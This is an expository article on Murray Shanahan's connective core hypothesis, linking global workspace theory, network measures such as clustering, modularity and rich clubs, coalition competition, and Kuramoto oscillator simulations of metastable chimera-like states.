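# Shanahan's connective core hypothesis and coalitions of brain processes

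## Global workspace theory and the measures used to describe networks

The connective core hypothesis is the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan's proposal for how a brain with many separate processes acts as a whole. He set it out in *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) and *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012). He proposes that a small set of hub regions, densely connected to one another, connects the rest of the brain, and that temporary coalitions of processes compete to control these hubs. The hypothesis combines two older bodies of work, the mathematics of networks and a theory of consciousness called global workspace theory.

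### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988. According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, he started from the question of how a nervous system that does an enormous number of things in parallel, most of them unconsciously, could produce a stream of consciousness that is serial and very narrow.

Global workspace theory proposes an architecture with two kinds of component. One is a large set of specialist processes, such as recognising a face or parsing a sentence, which run unconsciously and in parallel. The other is the global workspace, a shared resource that can hold very little at once. Specialists compete, alone or in cooperating groups, to get their content into the workspace. Content that enters the workspace is broadcast, meaning that it becomes available to all the specialists at once, and then the competition resumes.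 A person is conscious of whatever currently occupies the workspace, while processing that stays local to the specialists remains unconscious.

Shanahan gives the example of a man who is vacuuming while thinking about his holiday. He picks up his glasses case from the floor and puts it on the bookcase, and some hours later he has no idea where it is. His visual and motor processes handled the case properly, but according to the theory, the sight of it never reached the workspace, so the processes that lay down memories had no access to it.

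Baars took the architecture from artificial intelligence, where programmers had built "blackboard" systems in which many specialised programs cooperate through one shared memory. Baars and Franklin (2003) later reduced the theory to a few assumptions: the brain is a collection of distributed specialist networks, consciousness is associated with a fleeting memory whose contents reach many of them, and the same workspace can integrate competing and cooperating inputs. These assumptions concern functions, which almost any physical medium might perform. *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, a comparison of theories of consciousness, gives the example of the bloodstream, which pools hormones and nutrients from many sources and delivers them to cells throughout the body. The comparison is a little unfair, since hormones do not compete for a single place in the blood, but it shows how few physical requirements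 Baars's definition includes.

### The global neuronal workspace

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues proposed the global neuronal workspace hypothesis, which gives the workspace a physical basis in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) restate it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on experiments with the language model Claude. The workspace consists of pyramidal neurons (excitatory cells of the cortex) with axons long enough to reach distant areas. These neurons occur throughout the brain but are denser in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* places most of them in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, with some in layer 5, and describes their long-range connections as reciprocal.

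Reciprocal connections allow activity to sustain itself, because a frontal neuron excites a sensory one, which excites the frontal neuron in return. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists the conditions under which a visual stimulus becomes conscious on this account. Neurons in visual areas must explicitly represent its features. Their activity must then be strong and long-lasting enough to reach a second stage of processing, which involves parietal and prefrontal areas. Finally, in a step called ignition, signals passing up from the senses and amplification coming back down must together tip neurons across the brain into a coherent, reverberating state.

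Ignition is sudden and all-or-none. Dehaene and colleagues date it to about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. A subliminal stimulus sets off only a local wave of activity that soon dies away. Dehaene and Naccache point out that when a stimulus is exactly at the threshold of visibility, identical presentations can produce two distinct groups of responses, one with ignition and one without. The hypothesis also accounts for why consciousness is narrow. While one content occupies the workspace, others must wait or go unnoticed, which is why people attending to one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

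This account is far more specific than Baars's theory, but a type of cell and a list of areas where it is common do not determine the pattern of connections. The long axons might converge on a few regions, through which most of the traffic between distant areas would have to pass, or they might run between many different pairs of areas, with no region much more central than the rest. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, Shanahan recalls that he found the work of Dehaene's group compelling but largely confined to the human brain, and that he wanted an account that would also fit birds, whose brains are organised very differently. Network theory offered a way to describe a pattern of connections without reference to the anatomy of any one species.

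### Nodes, links and two kinds of connectivity

In mathematics, a network is a set of nodes and a set of links between pairs of nodes. In whole-brain studies, a node is usually a region. What a link represents depends on the data, and Rubinov and Sporns (2010) stress the need to distinguish between kinds of links in *Complex network measures of brain connectivity*.

In a network of structural connectivity, a link is a physical connection, typically a tract of white matter. Researchers find such tracts by injecting tracers into animal brains or by scanning living people with diffusion MRI. In a network of functional connectivity, a link is a statistical relation between two regions whose activity rises and falls together. Two regions can have a strong functional link without a tract between them, for instance because both receive signals from a third. Effective connectivity is the causal influence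 of one region on another, which researchers can estimate by disturbing one region and recording what happens elsewhere.

Neither structural nor functional data measure communication directly. Shanahan observes that a tract might carry little influence. Correlated activity is a better sign of influence at the time of recording, but it does not show what influence a region could have in other circumstances. The results also depend on choices the researcher makes beforehand. Networks based on different divisions of the cortex generally cannot be compared quantitatively, and the cut-off below which a weak link is treated as absent is often arbitrary.

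### Distance and clustering in a twelve-node network

A small network of twelve nodes in three groups of four (A1 to A4, B1 to B4 and C1 to C4) illustrates the measures. Each node is linked to every other node in its group, which makes six links per group. A1, B1 and C1 are also linked to one another, so the network has 3 × 6 + 3 = 21 links. Twelve nodes form 66 pairs, so the link density is 21/66, or 0.32.

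The degree of a node, written kᵢ for node i, is the number of its links. A1, B1 and C1 have degree 5 and the other nine nodes have degree 3. (Where links differ in strength, researchers add up the strengths instead of counting.)

The path length dᵢⱼ between nodes i and j is the number of links on the shortest route between them. The mean path length of the network is the average over all pairs:

L = (sum of dᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

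Here 21 pairs are direct neighbours. Another 18 pairs, each made up of a hub and an ordinary node in a different group, are two hops apart. The remaining 27 pairs are ordinary nodes in different groups, and they are three hops apart. For example, the route from A2 to B2 passes through A1 and B1. The distances sum to 21 + 36 + 81 = 138, so L = 138/66 = 2.09 hops.

Global efficiency averages the inverse of the distance instead:

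E = (sum of 1/dᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

In the example, efficiency is (21 + 18/2 + 27/3)/66 = 0.59. Efficiency is more useful than mean path length when a network splits into disconnected parts. If A1 lost its links to B1 and C1, no route would connect group A to the rest, and the mean path length would become infinite. An infinite distance adds zero to the efficiency, which would drop to 0.38 and remain usable. Rubinov and Sporns therefore prefer efficiency for studies of damage.

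Both measures describe integration, the ease with which distant nodes can affect one another. The clustering coefficient describes the opposite tendency, towards local groups. For a single node it is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are also neighbours of each other:

Cᵢ = 2tᵢ / (kᵢ(kᵢ − 1))

where tᵢ is the number of triangles that include node i. All three neighbours of A2 have links to one another, so its coefficient is 1. A1 has five neighbours, which form ten pairs, and only four of those pairs have a link: three inside group A, plus B1 with C1. Its coefficient is 0.4. The mean over the network is (9 × 1 + 3 × 0.4)/12 = 0.85.

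This clustering is high. If the same 21 links were scattered at random, two neighbours of a node would be about as likely to be linked as any other pair, with a probability of 0.32. The mean path in such a random network would be roughly two hops, hardly shorter than the 2.09 here. The network therefore fits the definition of a small-world network that Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced in 1998, because it has much more clustering than a random network and nearly the same path length. Real small-world networks are usually far sparser than this one.

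### Modules and hubs

A module is a group of nodes with many links inside the group and few links out of it. To find modules, an algorithm tries different ways of dividing up the network and looks for the division with the highest modularity:

Q = sum over modules of [eᵤᵤ − aᵤ²]

Here eᵤᵤ is the share of links inside module u, and aᵤ is the share of link ends that belong to the module's nodes. The squared term, aᵤ², is the share of links that would fall inside the module by chance. In the example, each group contains 6 of the 21 links and a third of the link ends, so Q = 3 × (6/21 − 1/9) = 0.52. On large networks the search is approximate, and different algorithms can return somewhat different modules.

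Once a network has modules, it is possible to ask how a node spreads its links among them. The participation coefficient is

Pᵢ = 1 − sum over modules of (kᵢ(m)/kᵢ)²

where kᵢ(m) is the number of links from node i to module m. A1 has three links in its own module and one to each of the others, so its participation is 1 − (9 + 1 + 1)/25 = 0.56. The highest possible value with three modules is 0.67. A2 has all its links at home and a participation of 0.

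A connector hub is a well-connected node with high participation. A provincial hub has low participation and unusually many links inside its own module. The twelve-node network has no provincial hubs, because every node has exactly three links inside its own module. Participation alone is not enough to identify a hub, because it doesn't measure how many links a node has. For example, a node with only two links, each to a different module, scores 0.5.

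Some researchers instead define hubs by betweenness, which is the fraction of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. A1 has a betweenness of 24/55, or 0.44, and A2 has a betweenness of 0. The criteria agree in this example, but on real data they can classify different regions as hubs.

Hubs tend to stand out less in functional networks. A2 and B2 have no direct connection, but if signals travel between them through A1 and B1, their activity may become correlated, which adds a link from A2 to B2 in the functional network. With enough of these added links, ordinary nodes have nearly as many links as the hubs. Rubinov and Sporns warn that this makes measures of centrality less sensitive in functional data.

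Rewiring the example can show which measures detect hubs. The three groups stay the same, but the three links between them now join six different nodes: A1 to B1, B2 to C2, and C3 to A3, so no node has more than one link outside its group.

| Measure | Three hubs | No hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 21 | 21 |
| Mean path length | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Global efficiency | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Modularity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
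| Mean clustering | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Highest participation | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Highest betweenness | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The first four rows are the same for the versions with and without hubs, so short paths and clear modules are not evidence that a network has a core. A signal can cross the version without hubs in just as few hops.

### The rich club and null networks

The remaining measure concerns the links among the hubs themselves. A network has a rich club if its high-degree nodes have more links to one another than their degrees alone would lead one to expect. The usual starting point is the rich-club coefficient:

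φ(k) = 2E / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of nodes with degree above k, and E is the number of links among those nodes. It is simply the link density within the club. In the version with three hubs, set k at 4. Three nodes qualify and all three possible links exist, so φ = 6/6 = 1, the highest value there is.

Nodes with many links are more likely to be linked to each other whatever the design of the network, so this does not prove that there is a tightly knit core. Colizza, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*, showed that φ rises with degree even in a completely random network. They derived a baseline for large random networks, k²/(⟨k⟩n), where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and n the number of nodes. For the hubs in the example, the baseline is 25/(3.5 × 12), or about 0.6, so more than half of the links in the club would be expected by chance.

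Null networks, which are randomised copies of the original, provide a better baseline. To make each copy, a program repeatedly picks two links and swaps their ends, so that A2–A3 and B2–B3 become, say, A2–B3 and B2–A3. It rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing link or join a node to itself. Every node keeps its degree, but the pattern of links is otherwise randomised. The researcher then divides the observed coefficient by the average over many such copies, and a ratio above 1 indicates a rich club.

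The correction can reverse a conclusion about whether a network has a rich club. Earlier work had reported a rich club among the most connected parts of the Internet, based on the raw coefficient. Colizza and colleagues compared the same kind of map with its null networks and found no rich club. They also found none among the interacting proteins of yeast, but they did find one in a network of scientific co-authors.

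With the rough baseline of 0.6, the three-hub example has a ratio of about 1.7. The version without hubs, where the six nodes of degree 4 form the club, has a ratio close to 1. Even 1.7 is weak evidence in a network this small, because if each link between hubs appears independently with probability 0.6, all three appear about one time in five.

The result also depends on the choice of null network. Suppose the randomisation preserves the modules and the number of links each node has outside its module, as well as the degrees. Only A1, B1 and C1 have outside links, two each, and the only way to place these links is to join the three hubs to one another. Every randomised copy therefore has the same complete club, and the ratio is exactly 1. The example has a rich club relative to networks that preserve only its degrees, but the modules and the outside link counts fully account for that club.

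## Shanahan's theoretical argument for a connective core

Shanahan's argument for a connective core starts from animal behaviour. An animal in an unfamiliar situation sometimes has to combine skills it has never used together, and Shanahan asked what sort of wiring would allow its brain to do so. His chief example was Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. In 2002 Betty had to get a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube after her mate had flown off with the right tool. She bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of tool bending in cockatoos, reports that human children fail at this problem up to the age of five and that most succeed only at eight.

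Shanahan interpreted Betty's success as a combination of her experience with bending pliable materials and her experience with using tools to reach food. Nothing in the situation indicated that bending was relevant to getting food, and a bird would have far too many combinations of skills to try them one at a time.

Later fieldwork has weakened this example. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, describe 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools from natural materials. Ten deliberately bent the shafts, and one wedged the stick into a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done. Betty had lived in the wild as a young bird, so she may simply have applied an old routine to a new material. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that she understood the task, but they note that the original experiment had no control condition in which bending was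 unnecessary. They regard the rook as a more convincing case, because rooks have also made hooks from wire and do not use foraging tools in the wild.

In Shanahan's theory, an animal can carry out a practised routine without its connective core. If Betty's bending was a routine, it does not illustrate what the core is for. The theoretical question remains, however, because Shanahan used the bird experiments as motivation and did not try to explain their results, and because people often combine skills they learned separately.

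### The coalition formation problem

Shanahan uses "process" to mean a population of neurons with some specialised function, such as a patch of visual cortex that responds to motion. Processes exist at many scales and overlap. He compares them to groups in a department-store crowd, which an observer can divide up in several equally good ways. Two processes are coupled when each continuously influences the other, and a coalition is a set of coupled processes that act together for a while. For example, when a dog follows a scent, the processes that control its sniffing, head movements and walking form a coalition with the processes that recognise smells. The coalition breaks up when the dog hears a friend bark.

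Evolution or learning has already supplied the connections for a coalition like this one. A brain with only such coalitions could switch between them but could not form new ones. The coalition formation problem is how a brain can assemble a coalition from processes that have no established connection with one another. The new coalition should also be useful, since a courtship dance does not help an animal get food that is just out of reach. Only one coalition can control the body at a time, because an animal cannot move left and right at once.

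The simplest solution would be to link every pair of processes directly, but n processes would need n(n − 1)/2 links, a number that grows roughly with the square of n. For 1,000 processes, that is 499,500 links. If each process were instead linked to one of ten hubs, and all the hubs were linked to each other, 1,000 + 45 = 1,045 links would be enough, and no two processes would be more than three links apart.

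The saving matters because long axons take up space and use energy. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that cortical areas are less densely connected in larger brains than in smaller ones, and attributes the difference to the limited volume of the skull.

This argument rules out a brain in which everything connects to everything, but it does not establish that the brain needs hubs. The twelve-node example network had equally short paths without them. Shanahan notes that modular small-world networks seem able to balance local and global activity whether or not they have a pronounced core. Hubs add a shared route. If most couplings between distant processes must pass through the same few regions, those regions cannot serve all of them at once. The rest of Shanahan's argument depends on this limited capacity.

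### Two definitions and a two-part hypothesis

In his 2010 book, Shanahan first defines the connective core for networks whose links are all equally strong. It consists of the connector hubs and the links that join them. In the three-hub version of the twelve-node network, the core is A1, B1 and C1 and the three links between them.

Links in brain maps differ in strength, so he also gives a version for weighted networks, with a threshold θ:

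- A node belongs to the core if it is a hub, or if it has a link to a hub with a weight above θ.
- Two nodes in the core have a link within the core if the network contains a link between them with a weight above θ.

The size of the core depends on θ. Suppose the links between the three hubs have a weight of 3, the link from A1 to A2 has a weight of 2, and all other links have a weight of 1. If θ is 2.5, the core is the same as before. If θ is 1.5, A2 joins it. If θ is 0.5, the core is the whole network, and if θ is 3.5, it is the three hubs with no links between them. Shanahan does not fix a value for θ. He introduced the weighted version to describe a band of strongly connected regions in a map of the human cortex that Hagmann and colleagues published in 2008.

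In 2012 Shanahan described the core as a small set of hubs that are central to the whole network and richly connected to each other. This wording is stricter because it requires dense connections among the hubs and excludes an ordinary region that happens to have one strong link to a hub.

Shanahan hypothesizes that the brain contains a network with a pronounced connective core, which can spread the influence of a process or coalition throughout the brain. He also hypothesizes that only one coalition at a time can take over this core. A wiring map can provide evidence that the core exists, but it can't show whether one coalition excludes the others, because it doesn't record activity. In 2012 Shanahan further proposed that an animal needs a connective core for cognitive integration, which means bringing everything it knows to bear on its current situation.

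### Broadcast, coupling and competition

Shanahan gives the core three roles: it is a locus of broadcast, a medium of coupling and an arena for competition.

Broadcast activates the relevant processes. Suppose an animal sees a straight piece of wire. Activity in its visual areas affects the hubs, which affect much of the forebrain. This activates processes connected with what the animal could do with a wire, such as picking it up, pecking at it or prodding something with it, while others stay quiet. All the processes receive the broadcast in parallel and each either responds or does not, so no central component has to search through everything the animal knows. Shanahan, in *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, traces the idea to a 2005 paper he wrote with Baars on the frame problem, the question of how a mind with limited resources finds what is relevant in a vast store of knowledge.

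In this sense of broadcast, a hub may send different signals to different areas, as long as each area's response varies with what the hub is doing. Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, had required messages in a form that all the specialist processes could interpret, but by 2010 he had dropped this condition. Without it, broadcast is easier for a brain to achieve but harder for an experimenter to detect, because there may be no single pattern that appears everywhere.

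Once the relevant processes are active, they still have to influence one another. Any process can affect the core and be affected by it, so two processes with no direct link can become coupled through the hubs. Shanahan thinks the brain probably opens and closes these routes through synchronised rhythms. He follows the neuroscientist Pascal Fries's hypothesis that two populations of neurons communicate well when their rhythms are aligned, because signals then arrive when the receiving neurons are easiest to excite. Familiar coalitions can also use direct links between processes, but Shanahan assumes that these links are not flexible enough to support new coalitions.

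Coalitions compete because the hubs have limited capacity. Shanahan compares the core to a telephone network, where callers on a busy line once had to wait their turn and may now get a slightly worse connection, but everyone gets a fair share. He hypothesizes that in the connective core, one coalition instead comes to drive the activity of the hubs, and members of other coalitions can no longer communicate through them.

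The core's roles in coupling, competition and broadcast are aspects of a single event. Coalitions compete to establish couplings through the hubs. The winning coalition takes up the core's capacity, and the hubs, which reach the whole brain, broadcast its influence.

### Why the winning states have to be metastable

If only one coalition can hold the core at a time, the states of the core form a series. Each step in the series results from a very large number of processes competing and cooperating in parallel. Some tasks, such as mental arithmetic, need this serial order because the result of one operation has to be available before the next can begin.

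Shanahan bases his account of a single step on attractor networks. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system converges to and returns to after a small disturbance. A Hopfield net, for example, is a network of simple artificial neurons with feedback connections. Each neuron updates its state using only the states of its neighbours, yet the net converges on the stored pattern closest to the input without any part of it going through the patterns one by one.

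A brain could not work with true attractors, because a system that reaches one stays there until something outside moves it. Shanahan therefore proposes that coalitions are metastable, meaning that the brain stays near one state for a while and then moves on without settling. A coalition can end when a new stimulus changes which states are attractive, or when its own internal activity eventually breaks it up. Shanahan later described this succession of temporary states as the unfolding content of consciousness.

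He illustrates this with a fly in a room full of tubes. The fly buzzes around inside one tube until it happens to reach the rim. Then it wanders erratically through the room until it gets caught in another tube. It may visit the same tube several times and go on to a different one each time.

This unpredictability is useful for planning. A computer that searches through possible plans usually keeps a list of untried options, called a stack, so that it can return to an earlier point and take a different branch. Shanahan argues that brains have no stack and don't need one. If tiny differences determine which state comes next, a brain can return to a state and continue differently. Some information, such as a goal, still has to last from one step to the next, and it can because some members of a defeated coalition remain active and may join a later one. Shanahan attributes this kind of memory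 in mammals to the prefrontal cortex.

A brain needs an enormous repertoire of coalitions, which metastability alone does not guarantee, since a system that flips between two states forever is also metastable. Shanahan connects this repertoire with a balance between segregation and integration. If processes are too segregated, unfamiliar partners cannot influence each other, and if they are too integrated, they all do the same thing. He suggests that the brain stays close to the boundary between these conditions and moves slightly towards integration whenever a coalition becomes dominant. Coupled oscillators in his simulation formed metastable coalitions, though their network had no connective core.

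These dynamics would make new coalitions possible, but they do not explain why a useful one would win. A Hopfield net retrieves patterns it has already stored, whereas a solution like Betty's was supposed to be new. Shanahan says experience makes some coalitions more likely than others, but he focuses on the wiring and dynamics and does not explain how the animal learns which new combinations are promising.

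### The commuter at Victoria Station

Shanahan's fullest illustration is an imaginary commuter who crosses Victoria Station in London on his way to the Underground. He makes this journey every working day and is on autopilot. He passes a newspaper kiosk on the left because the other side is crowded, and when he brushes against someone he apologises. If a psychologist stopped him at the steps, he could not say which side of the kiosk he had passed and would not remember apologising.

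Three coalitions, which Shanahan labels by colour, are active in the man's brain as he walks. The red coalition guides his movement. Its processes detect familiar landmarks, register the ground at each step, track the people nearby and adjust his path. The blue coalition is made up of processes involved in thinking about a report he has to finish, and the green coalition of processes involved in going over a quarrel he had with his wife at breakfast. The green coalition wins the competition with the blue one for the connective core.

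As the green coalition's influence spreads, processes throughout the brain respond to the quarrel. He feels regret, finds words for an apology and decides to phone home from the office. Working memory holds the words, and episodic memory records the whole train of thought. Meanwhile, the red coalition keeps him walking.

Then he comes across a crowd outside the Underground, which has closed because of an emergency. A magenta coalition forms, including the visual process that recognised the crowd and the motor process that slows him down. It takes over the core, and its broadcast starts a new competition over what to do next. He decides to go for a coffee. When the psychologist questions him in the coffee shop, he can describe the crowd and the woman in a bright yellow T-shirt who handed him a leaflet.

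The red coalition's members are in distant parts of the brain, are tightly coupled and control his behaviour, yet he is not conscious of what they do. On this account, a coalition can be widespread and well coordinated without being conscious. To be conscious, it must also dominate the connective core. The red coalition doesn't need the core because its members already have the connections they need. This suggests that a skill should depend heavily on the core while a person is learning it, and less and less with practice.

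The example is a thought experiment. It describes what a psychologist who could see everything in the commuter's brain and replay events would observe if the hypothesis were true. It provides no evidence that brains work this way.

### Comparison with workspace neurons and the dynamic core

Dehaene and his colleagues define their workspace by its long-range neurons, while Shanahan defines the core by its position in a network, so the two definitions can apply to different regions. An area with many long-axon neurons would not be a connector hub if those axons all ran to other areas in the same module. A cluster of neurons in a bird's forebrain could belong to a connective core even though birds lack the layered cortex of mammals. Shanahan regards his proposal as an extension of Dehaene's. He suggests that the core is the likely anatomical location of the global neuronal workspace, and adds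 the claim that long-range traffic converges on a small set of regions.

Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi's dynamic core has a similar name to the connective core but is a different kind of thing. It is a cluster of neuronal groups that, for hundreds of milliseconds, interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. The cluster must also be able to take on a very large number of activity patterns. *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness* explains that "dynamic" refers to the cluster's changing composition, and *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* notes that the hypothesis deliberately names no fixed set of brain areas. Edelman attributed the coupling of distant areas to reentry, which Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, define as the continuous two-way exchange of signals along reciprocal fibres.

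In Shanahan's vocabulary, the dynamic core corresponds to a coalition, whereas the connective core is the structure that coalitions compete to control.

| Proposal | What it consists of | Does its membership change from moment to moment? |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Neurons with long-range axons | No, but different subsets are active for different contents |
| Connective core | Hub regions and the major links between them | No |
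| Dynamic core | Whichever groups of neurons currently form the cluster | Yes |

Shanahan considers the dynamic core compatible with global workspace theory. A coalition that has taken over the hubs could also be a dynamic core, but a dynamic core could in principle form without any hubs.

There is strong evidence that consciousness requires activity that is both integrated and varied. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, reviewed 182 studies that used measures of this combination. They report that every study that compared the presence of consciousness with its absence confirmed that these measures are reliable. This supports the dynamic core hypothesis and fits Shanahan's balance of segregation and integration. It doesn't show whether the brain needs a connective core to produce such activity, because Shanahan expects modular small-world networks without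 a core to produce it too.

### Does influence follow the wiring?

Shanahan defends his use of wiring maps by arguing that the brain's wiring is good evidence of how information and influence flow. A brain region can directly influence another only if it has a direct connection to it. He contrasts this with the Internet, where computers split a message into packets that can travel by different routes, so a map of the cables reveals little about where the information goes.

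This is hard to dispute as a statement about direct influence. But the core mainly serves to connect processes that have no direct link, which requires two further conditions. Signals between distant regions must mostly travel through the hubs, even where longer routes around them exist, and the hubs must preserve enough of the information they receive. In the three-hub network, every route from A2 to B2 passes through A1. If A1 responded only to the total activity of A2, A3 and A4, B2's activity could not depend on which of the three was active, even though the wiring would be the same.

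*An information integration theory of consciousness*, which sets out a rival theory, notes that anatomical connections may or may not be functional, depending on the brain's physiological state. The routes that signals take may therefore change over time even when the anatomy stays the same.

### One winner or a shared channel

A bottleneck forces some form of rationing but does not determine which. In Shanahan's own telephone comparison, for example, callers on a busy line can take turns or put up with a worse connection. He assumes that the core instead works by winner-takes-all, and supports this assumption with an argument about behaviour and a possible mechanism.

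The argument about behaviour is that an animal has only one body, which, as Shanahan had already stressed in 2005, cannot move in two directions at once. Incompatible commands must therefore not both reach the muscles. But this does not require a single winner at every earlier stage. The commuter, for example, can walk while he regrets his quarrel. Another structure might resolve conflicts between actions. Shanahan mentions the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei beneath the cortex that other researchers have proposed for this role, and he presumes that the same competitive mechanisms operate in the contest for the core.

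The possible mechanism is again synchrony. If two populations of neurons with conflicting rhythms send signals to a third, the third tends to synchronize with one of them and becomes less receptive to the other. A small initial advantage can grow until one population has excluded its rival. For this to produce a single winner in the whole core, the hubs must also pull one another into the same rhythm. Otherwise one coalition could occupy some of the hubs while a rival occupied the rest. Shanahan thinks it reasonable to suppose they do, because they have so many links to one another. It therefore matters whether the hubs form a rich club. If they had few links to one another, there would be much less reason to expect one coalition to occupy them all.

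Even so, two coalitions might share the core by taking turns very quickly. Shanahan suggests that when someone looks at a red circle and a blue triangle, fast rhythms might allow the brain to alternate between the two objects and process both almost at once, much as a single processor can run several programs. He also cites work by Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene suggesting that successive steps in a simple arithmetic task partly overlap, and considers this consistent with his view.

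The claim that one coalition wins at a time therefore needs a time scale to be testable. If coalitions alternated every few hundredths of a second, only one would occupy the core at any instant, but they would share it over a whole second. Experiments in which people do two tasks at once could help distinguish sharing from winner-take-all competition. If coalitions share the core, both tasks should suffer somewhat, whereas if a single coalition wins, one task should proceed almost normally while the other waits.

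### From cognition to consciousness

The 2012 paper is mainly about cognition, whereas the 2010 book also offers a theory of consciousness. Shanahan connects the two using lapses of attention. A man arrives at a friend's house and absent-mindedly takes out his own front-door key. A distracted amateur plumber removes the pipe under a sink, then pours its dirty contents down the same sink. In each case the person knows better, but the knowledge has no effect on what they do. Shanahan concludes that the whole system can respond to the situation in the conscious condition, whereas only part of it does in these lapses.

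The examples show that awareness and the full use of one's knowledge often fail together, but dreams suggest that a person can be aware without making full use of what they know. Sarasso and colleagues count dreaming as a conscious state because people can describe their dreams afterwards, yet dreamers make very little use of what they know about the room they are sleeping in.

Shanahan distinguishes dynamical integration from cognitive integration. A system is dynamically integrated when the activity of the whole influences each of its parts. An animal is cognitively integrated when it brings all its resources to bear on its situation. A dreaming brain could be dynamically integrated without being cognitively integrated. If consciousness accompanies dynamical integration, then clever behaviour such as toolmaking is only indirect evidence of consciousness, because it is a sign of cognitive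 integration.

The philosopher David Chalmers has raised the more general objection that global workspace theory does not explain why making information available throughout the brain should give rise to experience. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Shanahan denies that there is a private inner realm left to explain after a full account of behaviour and brain processes. Readers who find this unconvincing can still accept that the connective core explains which information a person can report and use.

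### Shanahan's cautions and predictions

In the preface to the 2010 book, Shanahan calls the work highly speculative. He also warns against attaching too much importance to any single region, since a workspace is distributed by nature, and against relying on any one wiring map while the mapping techniques were still new. In 2012 he added that an animal with a connective core need not be clever, and that the core may first have evolved because it saved space and energy. If so, finding a core in a brain is not enough to show that it serves as a workspace.

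The hypothesis still makes several predictions that general versions of global workspace theory do not. The most direct is that the brain of every animal with sophisticated cognition should be wired as a modular small-world network with a pronounced core, however different its anatomy is from ours. In birds, Shanahan expected the core to include the hippocampal region and the nearest equivalent of the prefrontal cortex, and he was already testing this in the pigeon. Less clever animals may also have a core, but a clever animal without one would count against the hypothesis.

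Recordings of brain activity should show periods when one coalition dominates the hubs and distant regions are synchronized. Short bursts of competition should separate these periods. The membership of the dominant coalition should vary widely, and the hubs should be most involved when a task is new.

When an awake person processes a stimulus or performs an action unconsciously, this should affect local processes and perhaps behaviour but have little effect on the hubs. Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia need a different explanation, because the long-range wiring stays in place. The hypothesis has to predict that the brain's dynamics change in these states so that the hubs no longer support a succession of varied, brain-wide coalitions.

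Damage to a single hub would not necessarily end consciousness because, as Shanahan notes, there are usually several paths between any two nodes. If the whole core stopped working but the direct links between practised processes survived, an animal should keep its old habits but lose the ability to combine them in new ways.

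## Computer simulations of coalitions that form and break up

A simulation can show whether simple interacting parts ever produce the metastable coalitions that Shanahan's theory requires, and what kind of network they need.

In 2008 Shanahan published two models, one of competition in the cortex and one of networks divided into communities. Both were built from spiking neurons, which are simulated cells that fire discrete pulses. *Metastable Chimera States in Community-Structured Oscillator Networks* (Shanahan, 2009) replaced the neurons with oscillators, which are much simpler. The journal version came out in 2010, and neuroscientists still use the model and its measures.

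### The oscillator model

An oscillator repeats the same cycle, and its phase, θ, is an angle that gives its current position in the cycle. Shanahan's network contains 256 oscillators in eight communities of 32. Each oscillator has two-way links to the 31 others in its community and to 32 oscillators chosen at random from the other seven. The oscillators are identical, and the model has no noise or outside input, so any change in its behaviour comes from the oscillators' effects on one another.

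The phase of oscillator i changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ω + (1/64) × sum over j of Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − α)

This is a variant of the Kuramoto model, the standard mathematical model of synchronisation. The natural frequency ω is 1. The coupling strength Kᵢⱼ is 0.6 for two oscillators in the same community, 0.4 for linked oscillators in different communities, and 0 for unlinked oscillators. The phase lag α is fixed.

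Without the lag, coupling draws phases together, because an oscillator slightly behind its neighbour speeds up and the neighbour slows down. The lag weakens this pull. Take just two oscillators with a phase difference δ, and let K stand for the strength of their coupling. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dδ/dt = −2K cos(α) sin(δ)

A small difference shrinks fastest when α is 0, where cos(α) is 1, and never changes when α is π/2, a quarter of a cycle, where cos(α) is 0. Shanahan describes the lag by how far it falls short of a quarter cycle, β = π/2 − α. At β = 0.1, the pull between two oscillators is about a tenth of its full strength.

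### Synchrony, metastability, chimera states and coalition entropy

To measure how synchronised a community is, treat each oscillator's phase as an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction θ. The synchrony of community c at time t is the length of the average arrow:

R(c, t) = |average of exp(iθ) over the oscillators in c|

If all 32 arrows point the same way, R is 1. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out and R is typically a little under 0.2.

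The metastability index λ is the variance of R over time, calculated for each community and averaged over all eight. It is zero if every community stays at a constant level of synchrony, whether high or low. A community that spends equal time at every level has a variance of 1/12 (about 0.083), which Shanahan treats as the practical maximum.

The chimera index χ reverses the calculation by taking the variance of R across the eight communities at each moment and averaging it over time. The name comes from chimera states, in which a network of identical oscillators splits into a synchronised part and an unsynchronised part. Panaggio and Abrams (2014), in *Chimera states*, explain that before 2002 researchers expected identical oscillators either to synchronise completely or to drift apart completely. Yoshiki Kuramoto and Dorjsuren Battogtokh then found a ring of oscillators in which some synchronised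 while the others drifted. Shanahan adapted a later version with two groups of oscillators. He calls the states in his own network "chimera-like" because the synchronised part keeps changing. Haugland (2021), in *The changing notion of chimera states, a critical review*, describes how the term came to cover many such variants.

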